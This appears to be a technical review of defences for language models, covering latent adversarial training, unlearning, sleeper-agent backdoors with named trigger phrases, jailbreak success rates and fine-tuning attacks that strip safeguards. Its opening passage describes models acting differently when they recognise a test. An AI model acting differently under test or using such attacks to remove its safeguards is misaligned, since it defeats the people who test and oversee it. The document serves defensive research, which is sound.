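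A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test, and one promising way to deal with this is to change its activations. In a 2025 experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews, Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the behaviour in themselves, but testers have no such reference for a behaviour that nobody planted. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish how a model behaves with real users if its behaviour depends on signs of being tested.

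## Adversarial training on internal activations

In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training failed because the search for prompts that cause bad behavior never found the trigger. But a trigger can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations, so a developer can disturb the activations directly instead of searching for prompts, a method called latent adversarial training (LAT). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied LAT to jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning, so its results allow a comparison of the three problems under one method.

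### How a training step works

The developer splits the network at a layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into probabilities for the answer. Each training step has two stages. First, the weights stay fixed while a search algorithm called the attacker follows the gradient to search for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model behave badly when added to the activations. The algorithm shortens $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. Then $\delta$ stays fixed while the developer adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

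An untargeted attacker tries to make the wanted answer $y$ unlikely:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the formula for adversarial training on prompts, except that the attacker changes the activations. A targeted attacker instead tries to produce a particular unwanted answer $\tilde y$, and the model trains against the disturbance it finds:

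$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The targeted form suits unlearning better because unlearning often specifies a text to forget but no desired answer. An untargeted attacker can also succeed by making the model output gibberish, and resisting that does little to suppress the knowledge to be forgotten. A targeted attacker looks for activations that make the model produce the text to be forgotten. If it finds them, the later layers can still produce that text, and training then lowers its probability under those activations. When there is no desired answer, the model's loss penalizes the text to be forgotten instead of rewarding a desired one.

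Activations are also easier to search than prompts, since they vary continuously and the attacker can follow a gradient. Sheshadri and colleagues expected that one disturbance might stand for many prompts, because activations represent ideas more abstractly than words do. These advantages don't guarantee robustness, because a prompt can move the activations further than $\epsilon$, and the attacker finds a strong disturbance but not necessarily the worst one.

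In most of their experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They also added a retain term, computed without perturbations.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $h=(-1,0)$, and the model is choosing between two answers. The unwanted answer's score exceeds the wanted answer's by $w\cdot h$, where $w=(3,4)$. This margin is $-3$, so the model gives the wanted answer. If the attacker may add a disturbance of length 1, its best choice is to move in the direction of $w$, with $\delta=w/\|w\|=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The margin becomes

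$$w\cdot(h+\delta)=w\cdot h+\|w\|=-3+5=2,$$

and the unwanted answer wins.

Ordinary training would have changed little here, because the loss on the wanted answer was only $\log(1+e^{-3})\approx0.05$. The disturbance raises this loss to $\log(1+e^{2})\approx2.13$, so training against it would change the model much more. As long as $w$ stays the same, the attacker can always add 5 to the margin, so training must push the undisturbed margin below $-5$. Moving $h$ to $(-1,-1)$ would do this, since the margin would be $-7$ without the disturbance and $-2$ with it.

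But $w$, which determines how these activations lead to the unwanted answer, has not changed. A perturbation longer than 1.4 could still bring that answer back, and later fine-tuning could move $h$ back to where it started. LAT can therefore succeed by adding a safety margin around a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues started with refusal training that raised the probability of a refusal and also lowered the probability of a harmful answer. It was therefore already close to unlearning. They then added LAT together with embedding-space adversarial training, which, like CAT, disturbs the numerical representation of the prompt's words. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, with MMLU accuracy in the last row:

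| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opening words of a compliant answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Prompts refined after each reply (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Automatic search for a string (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Strings of odd characters (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
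| *MMLU accuracy* | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

The additions lowered the success rate of every attack that refusal training had not already stopped, but they also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so the protection didn't come from refusing everything.

These figures don't isolate LAT's effect, because the last column also includes embedding-space training. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding-space training alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, it cut every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left LAT little room to improve. Adding LAT still gave the best average robustness. On all but one measure, the combination matched or outperformed R2D2, which trains against GCG attacks on actual prompts, and it used less than a seven-hundredth of R2D2's training computation.

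The rates are also somewhat uncertain because a language model classified which attacks had succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the supposed successes were false positives. They also manually found prompts that still jailbroke the finished Llama 3 model.

A repeat of the Llama 3 experiment used an untargeted attacker, which tried only to prevent a refusal. The resulting model kept more general ability than the one trained with a targeted attacker, and was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks. It did much worse against GCG and against attacks that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. This may be because both attacks push the model towards a particular kind of answer, as a targeted attacker does during training.

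### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues took five models from a competition whose organizers had planted backdoors in them. A secret phrase made each model answer harmful requests helpfully. The defender didn't know the phrase and had no examples of the model's replies to it, only a separate collection of harmless and harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one set of models on this collection with DPO alone, and another with DPO while a LAT attacker altered the activations to make the model favor the harmful answers.

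A reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones then scored the results, with higher scores meaning safer answers. For four of the five backdoors, the average rewards were:

| Trigger | Trigger present, before training | Trigger present, DPO | Trigger present, DPO with LAT | Trigger absent, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
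| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped with some triggers but barely affected "ILoveAppleJuice", while adding LAT made the answers much safer every time. For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO left the reward at about −12.7. Adding a competition team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts did not help DPO alone, but DPO with LAT on the same prompts raised the reward to 2.4. Adding LAT usually lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point compared with DPO alone, but the drop was 2.3 points in one run with reconstructed triggers.

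LAT could work without the trigger phrase because the attacker only had to find a perturbation of the activations that made the model prefer harmful answers. Training the model to resist such perturbations evidently also helped it resist the phrase's effect on the activations.

The results don't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. After LAT, the trigger still lowered the reward in all four models in the table, by as much as 3.9 points for "ILoveAppleJuice", so some link between the phrase and the behaviour probably remained. The researchers also didn't test whether more training would bring the backdoors back. To set up a targeted attack, a defender needs at least a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour. General harmfulness is easy to illustrate with existing data, but a defender who doesn't suspect that a model writes insecure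 code in certain years wouldn't know what to target.

### Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

The first unlearning experiment tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. The starting method trains the model on a version of the books with generic wording replacing the distinctive content. Sheshadri and colleagues strengthened it by also penalizing the original text, then compared it with and without LAT. They measured how familiar the models seemed with the novels when questioned in Spanish, under a jailbreak, or given a summary or excerpt in the prompt. The original model scored between 0.46 and 0.71 on these tests.

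The strengthened method scored between 0.03 and 0.12 without LAT and between 0.01 and 0.04 with it. The score fell most on prompts with a summary, from 0.12 to 0.04. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 45.6% without LAT to 43.9% with it, which is a noticeable loss given that the scores LAT improved were already low. None of these tests measured whether later fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

To remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, they used the WMDP texts and added LAT to RMU and to a gentler form of gradient ascent. The gentler form minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the next forget-set word. The gradient of this loss with respect to the word's score is $p$, so it shrinks as the word becomes unlikely, whereas in ordinary gradient ascent it grows.

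Training pushes less against a forgotten word as its probability $p$ falls, so the push could also stop too early. LAT counteracts this because the attacker makes the word likely again, which raises $p$ and keeps training pushing against it. With LAT, the gradient ascent model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to guessing, and the RMU model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 28.4% to 24.4%. RMU's MMLU accuracy was 1.2 points lower with LAT than without it.

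### Relearning from two examples

The relearning test gave the tester access to the weights and two texts from the relevant forget set. The tester fine-tuned each unlearned model briefly on those two texts, then gave it the WMDP questions again. These were the accuracies after relearning, averaged over three runs, with the original model for comparison:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
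| Original, no unlearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap for the methods without LAT and 59.9% for those with it. LAT was an improvement because accuracy after the same attack was lower with LAT in all four comparisons. The size of the benefit is uncertain, particularly for RMU on biology, where the difference was 7.3 points and the two averages had standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points.

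Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so most of the recovered accuracy must have come from information that the method had not removed from the weights. A tester with more data or time would presumably have recovered more than 59.9%.

The smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean that LAT made the models harder to retrain. For RMU on cybersecurity, relearning added 6.6 points whether or not the model had trained with LAT:

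$$\frac{35.0-28.4}{43.2-28.4}\approx45\%,\qquad \frac{31.0-24.4}{43.2-24.4}\approx35\%.$$

The share fell only because the model with LAT started from a lower score. For gradient ascent on biology, relearning added 28.5 points with LAT and 25.6 without. In these two cases, LAT improved the result by suppressing more knowledge before retraining, which then restored at least as many points as it did without LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, their hypothesis that LAT can remove the parts of the network behind an unwanted behaviour.

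### Latent adversarial unlearning

A month later, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, proposed a version designed for unlearning. To show why it was needed, they first used NPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about real people such as Stephen King, then searched for strings that would bring the facts back when added to a question. The strings recovered forgotten knowledge on 55.2% of the questions, even when the search had access only to the model before unlearning.

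Their defence, latent adversarial unlearning, places the attacker inside an unlearning loss. For gradient ascent the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ is the probability of the forget-set answer when the attacker adds $\delta$ at one layer. The attacker raises this probability and the developer lowers it, so both work on the same quantity in opposite directions. The same change to NPO gives a method called AdvNPO.

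The main test scored how much of the correct answer appeared in each reply, out of 100. The retained knowledge consisted of facts closely related to the forgotten person:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Knowledge to forget | Related knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent with the attacker | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
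| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |

The attacker helped NPO much more than it helped gradient ascent, probably because NPO gives an answer less weight in training once the answer becomes unlikely. The attacker's disturbance makes the answer likely enough for training to resume.

AdvNPO also lost more of the related knowledge. Across 12 comparisons on two models, adding the attacker reduced related knowledge by about 11% on average, and by as much as 41% with gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. General ability changed little in most cases. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare AdvNPO with a stronger run of plain NPO that forgot equally well, so some of the extra forgetting may reflect heavier unlearning.

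They then repeated the string attack on models unlearned with and without the attacker. The strings raised scores on forgotten facts by nearly twice as much in the models unlearned without it. This is good evidence that unlearning with the attacker improves resistance to prompts, but they didn't test whether fine-tuning could bring the facts back.

In tests on one unlearned model, disturbing the early layers worked best, while disturbing the late layers gave nearly the same result as plain unlearning. Disturbing the input embeddings didn't help, although embedding-space training had worked well against jailbreaks in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. Too many attack steps could weaken the unlearning. Even a small random disturbance with no search improved on the plain method, so part of the benefit may come from training under any disturbance, not just a worst-case one.

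### What later tests found

Che and colleagues included RMU with and without LAT in their 2025 comparison of unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Several of LAT's developers took part, so the test was unlikely to be hostile to it. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was:

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
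| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |

Here LAT gave worse results in every column, while MMLU accuracy was nearly the same, at 59% for RMU alone and 60% with LAT. The attacks added about as many points to both models, so the difference again came mainly from the starting score, which this time was higher with LAT. This contradicts the result on Zephyr-7B, but it doesn't show that LAT generally harms RMU, because Che and colleagues trained only one version of each method on one model. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is hard to tune and sensitive to the choice of data, layers and disturbance limit.

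LAT may also make refusals easier to disable for someone who can edit the activations. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained Llama-2-7B-chat with untargeted LAT and compared it with the original model and with a version trained on disturbed embeddings. They extracted a refusal direction from each model, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and removed it while the model answered. The LAT model then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for the model trained on disturbed embeddings. The difference between the LAT model and the original could be chance, but LAT clearly did worse than embedding-space training.

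After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. The LAT model resisted better when they removed the original model's refusal direction, but an attacker with the weights can compute the LAT model's own direction. They studied only one model and the untargeted form of LAT, so training against a targeted attacker might produce a different pattern.

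*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that adding LAT to circuit breakers made little overall difference, though it improved resistance to some prompt attacks. LAT's design is better suited to resisting prompt attacks than to resisting fine-tuning, because both prompt attacks and LAT's attack stage change the model's activations while its weights stay fixed.

The broadest test of tampering, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that LAT's developers had released. The testers had full access to the weights and activations, and they tuned each attack separately for each model. They counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a harder version of MMLU, since a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker.

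Every model, including the one with LAT, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under its worst attack. After the malicious attacks, the LAT model refused harmful requests about as rarely as the undefended Llama model, which refused 10% of the time. LAT's protection against jailbreaks therefore disappeared almost entirely once an attacker could retrain the model. Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, not unlearned knowledge, so their experiment doesn't repeat the relearning experiment on WMDP.

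## Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

Latent adversarial training keeps the weights fixed while the attacker searches, but anyone who fine-tunes a released model changes its weights. This can undo much of the effect of both safety fine-tuning and unlearning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples could remove its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in unlearning. They fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on six ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and sorting news articles by topic. None of the tasks involved biology, yet accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 32% to an average of 58% during the training. The original model,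 without unlearning, averaged 63% under the same fine-tuning.

A defence against later fine-tuning must leave the model able to learn ordinary tasks well, because many people download open-weight models to train them. A defence against jailbreaks does not have to meet this condition.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapt adversarial training to this problem by letting the attacker disturb the weights. Let $\delta$ be the change that relearning makes to the weights, $\ell_f$ the forget loss and $\ell_r$ the retain loss. If the attacker wants the opposite of what the forget loss rewards, and can move the weights by a distance of at most $\rho$, the developer's problem is

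$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big].$$

For a small $\rho$, the forget loss is close to a straight line around the current weights. With $g=\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$ for its gradient,

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top g.$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. It is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction of $g$ and uses the whole distance allowed, so

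$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|_2.$$

This is the objective of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced to help models do well on new data. It adds a penalty of $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

Suppose two unlearned models have the same forget loss, but their gradients have lengths 10 and 1. Ordinary unlearning treats them as equally good. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst case within reach is higher than the current loss by about 1.0 for one model and 0.1 for the other, so SAM prefers the model with the shorter gradient. (Fan and colleagues used a $\rho$ of 0.01. At 0.1, the disturbance interfered with the unlearning itself.)

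Minimizing the penalty directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. SAM avoids them by computing the forget gradient, stepping a distance $\rho$ in that direction, computing the gradient again at the new point, and applying the second gradient to the original weights. Each training step therefore needs three gradients instead of two, including the one for the retain loss.

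The formula differs from a real attack in two ways. It limits how far the weights can move, but an attacker can train past $\rho$, into a region where the forgotten material may be easy to recover. It also uses the gradient of the developer's forget loss, while an attacker usually trains on the ordinary prediction loss. With NPO the two can differ greatly, because NPO's gradient fades as an answer becomes unlikely, while the gradient of the prediction loss stays strong. Fan and colleagues found that SAM also flattened the prediction loss around their unlearned models, but they plotted it along two random directions, so the plots are weak evidence about the direction an attacker would take.

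### How much SAM prevents

In the main experiments, the tester had the weights of an unlearned Zephyr-7B and a small sample of texts from the forget set. The table gives percent accuracy, with the last four columns for the WMDP biology questions:

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
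| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

SAM helped a lot against the lightest attack but much less against 60 texts. The original model scores about 64%, so training on 60 texts closed roughly 97% of the gap for plain NPO and 76% with SAM. The last two columns involve the same amount of training, but different texts restored more of the SAM models' knowledge than repeated ones. NPO and gradient difference had also considerably lowered these models' general ability as measured by MMLU, on which the original scores about 58%.

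RMU preserved the model's general ability, but SAM did little to protect RMU's unlearning from later fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU updating only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Robustness improved when they perturbed seven layers during training instead of three.

They also tried four other ways to flatten the loss: averaging it over random disturbances, penalizing the gradient's length, penalizing the gradient's rate of change, and averaging the weights from several points in training. After relearning from 60 texts, these models scored between 57% and 60%, all better than plain NPO and worse than SAM.

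The benefit was smaller on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. NPO lowered the score for reproducing the text to zero with or without SAM, but relearning on part of the forget set restored most of the original score in every case. The news score returned to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 before unlearning. The score for the novels returned to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with 99.6 before unlearning.

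SAM also helped against jailbreaks, although the training included no adversarial prompts. A misleading prefix found by automated search clearly raised the plain NPO model's accuracy on WMDP, but not the SAM model's. Fan and colleagues compared each model's output with the original model's and found that the first few words had hardly changed with plain NPO but had changed with SAM. This matches the argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training is often only a few words deep. It's a correlation, though, and SAM could help against jailbreaks for other reasons.

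Work on image classifiers suggests that whether a flat loss helps unlearning depends on what the developer wants to forget. SAM normally keeps a network from memorizing noise in its training data. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) prove for a simple two-layer network that this advantage disappears on the forget set when the developer uses gradient ascent. SAM still improved the unlearning methods they tested, but their best method used SAM only on the retain set and made the loss on the forget set as sharp as possible. They wanted to remove the influence of particular images and did not study relearning in language models, so their result doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues.

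### Simulating the attack

SAM stands in for an attack with one short step. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, summarize its objective for refusals as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

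$A$ is an attack from a collection $\mathcal{A}$, and $A(\theta)$ denotes the weights after several steps of harmful fine-tuning. The DPO loss measures whether the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The developer then adjusts the pre-attack weights $\theta$ so that the model would behave better after the attack. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss with a penalty for moving the activations away from their original values.

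TAR trains against the kind of change a real attacker makes, which is its advantage over methods that disturb activations. However, the developer has to choose the attacks in advance, and simulating them at every step is slow.

A related approach lets harmful fine-tuning succeed but makes it ruin the model's general abilities. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that the gradient for learning harmful answers points in the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary text, so learning harmful answers makes the model less competent overall. Kuo and colleagues found that both TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

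### Invariance across fine-tuning tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted a cheaper defence against harmless fine-tuning. They borrowed from invariant risk minimization, a method for training one model that is already at its best in several different settings. If a model is already as good as it can be on a fine-tuning task, in the sense that its gradient there is zero, fine-tuning on that task has no reason to move the weights. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty for departing from this condition:

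$$\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $D$ is a set of fine-tuning data and $w$ is a single number that rescales the model's output. The penalty measures how much the loss on $D$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. Computing it takes little compute because $w$ is only one number, but it is a weak condition, since a model can satisfy it and still have a large gradient with respect to its billions of other weights.

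With a single set of school mathematics problems as $D$, ILU lowered the RMU model's average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions during the six kinds of harmless fine-tuning from 58% to 35%. For NPO, the average fell from 53% to 44%. The models learned the six tasks about as well as they did without ILU, and RMU's MMLU score did not fall. Using three datasets for $D$ brought no further gain, and using the forget set worked less well, probably because the penalty then conflicted with the unlearning.

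To explain the effect, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared how unlearning changed the weights with how later fine-tuning changed them. For plain NPO, the cosine of the angle between the two changes was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. For ILU it was 0.09, so the changes were nearly perpendicular. This comparison doesn't establish that the change in angle protected the model.

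They also compared ILU with TAR and LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six harmless tasks:

| Method | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 71 | 62.4 | – |
| NPO | 27 | 39 | 56.8 | 15 |
| LAT | 28 | 36 | 57.8 | 21 |
| TAR | 28 | 30 | 58.6 | 7,442 |
| NPO with ILU | 27 | 30 | 57.7 | 118 |

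TAR and ILU protected the model equally well here, but TAR took about five days to train and ILU about two hours. The comparison favours ILU in one respect, because TAR's simulated attacks prepare a model for fine-tuning on harmful data, which none of the six tasks involved.

SAM did better than ILU against an attacker who relearns from the forget set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr-7B models on 60 forget-set texts, and accuracy on the biology questions rose to 64% for plain RMU, 46% for RMU with ILU and 40% for RMU with SAM. Fan and colleagues, however, reported 60% for RMU with SAM. Several people worked on both papers, and both groups used the same model and the same number of texts for a single pass. Plain RMU also returned to 64% in both papers, so the attacks seem to have been about equally strong, and the difference probably comes from how each group applied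 SAM. Because the results differ this much, SAM needs testing under many settings before anyone relies on it.

### Noise in the activations

Two defences from 2024 target the activations that later fine-tuning would build on. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. It resembles RMU but explicitly aims to leave later fine-tuning little to recover. Vaccine, by Huang and colleagues, disturbs the activations during safety training so that the model learns to keep giving safe answers when its activations shift. It assumes that harmful fine-tuning will cause a similar shift so, as with LAT, the protection depends on how well the disturbed activations imitate real fine-tuning.

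RepNoise did little in a later test on invented authors from TOFU. The test measured how readily models could reproduce facts that were new to them after fine-tuning on those facts. After five passes through the data, Llama-3.2-1B scored 16.7 with RepNoise and 16.3 without any defence.

### Gradient sealing

That test comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), which has a broader aim than unlearning. They want to keep a model from learning forbidden material after its release, even if it never knew the material. A model that never knew the material has nothing to forget, so the developer can only make the material harder to learn.

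Their starting point is a bound on what one small step of fine-tuning can teach. Let $S$ be the model's score on the forbidden material, $\eta$ the size of the step and $g_a$ the attacker's gradient. Let $\Pi$ keep only the part of the gradient that affects the forbidden ability, and let $L$ limit how fast the score can change. Under their assumptions,

$$\Delta S\;\le\;\eta\,L\,\|\Pi g_a\|_2+O(\eta^2).$$

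The model's current score does not appear on the right-hand side, so two models that give identical answers can still learn at very different speeds.

Gradient sealing shrinks this gradient at particular units called gates. A gate computes $u=w^\top h$ from incoming activations $h$ and passes on $\phi(u)$, where $\phi$ is a function called SiLU. The gradient for the gate's weights is

$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h,$$

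where $c$ collects everything from the rest of the network. At $u=0$ the slope $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5. At $u=-5$ it is about −0.03 and at $u=-10$ about −0.0004, so a gate with a very negative input hardly learns from the text that produced it.

The developer finds the right gates by briefly training a disposable copy of the model on forbidden texts and recording which gates become more active. The developer then trains the original model with an ordinary forget and retain loss plus a penalty that pushes the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold. This needs no second derivatives and no simulated attack during the main training.

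Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether such gates matter in Qwen3.5-2B. While the model learned about new authors, they blocked all updates through the 10% of units in each layer that had reacted most in the disposable copy. The model learned 24% less than with normal fine-tuning. Blocking randomly chosen units had less effect, so the selected units do contribute to the learning, but most of the learning happened without them.

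The finished method only partly closes the gates it selects. On Qwen3.5-2B, it reduced the average size of the gates' slopes by 24% on the developer's forbidden texts, 23% on other texts about the same authors, and 11% on ordinary text.

In the main TOFU experiment, the tester had the weights and facts about 20 authors the models had never seen. The developer had other facts about the same authors. The table shows how readily each model reproduced the attacker's facts after five passes, on a scale from 0 to 100:

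| Model | No defence | NPO | NPO with SAM | ILU | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 13.6 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 25.6 | 22.8 | 25.1 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 |

Gradient sealing did best on the first three models, by small margins, but no method slowed the attack on Qwen3.5-9B. When the developer had exactly the facts the attacker would use, gradient sealing cut the 9B model's score to 45.1, but an attacker who kept training could still reach 96.1 without losing more than a tenth of the model's general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, when the developer and attacker had different facts, the best attack that preserved general ability reached 86.2 with gradient sealing and only 53.7 with no defence. This measure is noisy because it depends on which saved versions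 of the model pass the cutoff for general ability, but a defence should not score over 30 points worse on it than no defence.

Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. On three small models, two passes over harmless data brought the loss to within 0.005 of the undefended model's.

The same paper tested the defences on hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B already had. The attacker fine-tuned on half of the WMDP biology papers, and the developer had the other half. Late in the attack, accuracy was 34.1% with gradient sealing, 34.8% with plain RMU, 35.7% with RepNoise, 36.4% with NPO, 38.5% with NPO and SAM, and 40.0% with ILU. By these figures, SAM made NPO slightly less durable, and RMU was nearly as durable as the best method. But the attack was probably too mild to tell the defences apart, because RMU's accuracy had risen only from an average of 34.0% early in the attack, whereas Fan and colleagues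 brought RMU back to 64% with 60 texts.

### Tests by people who did not build the defence

Papers on tamper resistance often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. This comparison comes from a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench. Kuo and colleagues note that earlier researchers broke such safeguards with trivial adjustments to the fine-tuning. A developer who tests only a few versions of an attack may have missed the ones that work.

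TamperBench reduces this risk by tuning each attack to each model. It tested a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that TAR's developers had released. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, the clearest improvement among the five released defences. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, TAR had lowered the ordinary MMLU score by less than four points, but they had trained their own version for unlearning, on different data.

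Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. They used the settings from the original papers and averaged the harmfulness scores over the malicious attacks:

| Defence | General ability | Harmfulness after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | not reported in the summary | from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
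| T-Vaccine (a successor to Vaccine) and CTRL | from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models | still at least 0.70 |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | not reported in the summary | within 0.04 of no defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |

SDD is one of the defences that try to make a model degrade under harmful training, and CRL extends circuit breakers. T-Vaccine's result is the most discouraging, because the model lost most of its usefulness and an attacker could still make it comply. In a smaller trial of undefended models, larger models were no safer. Harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

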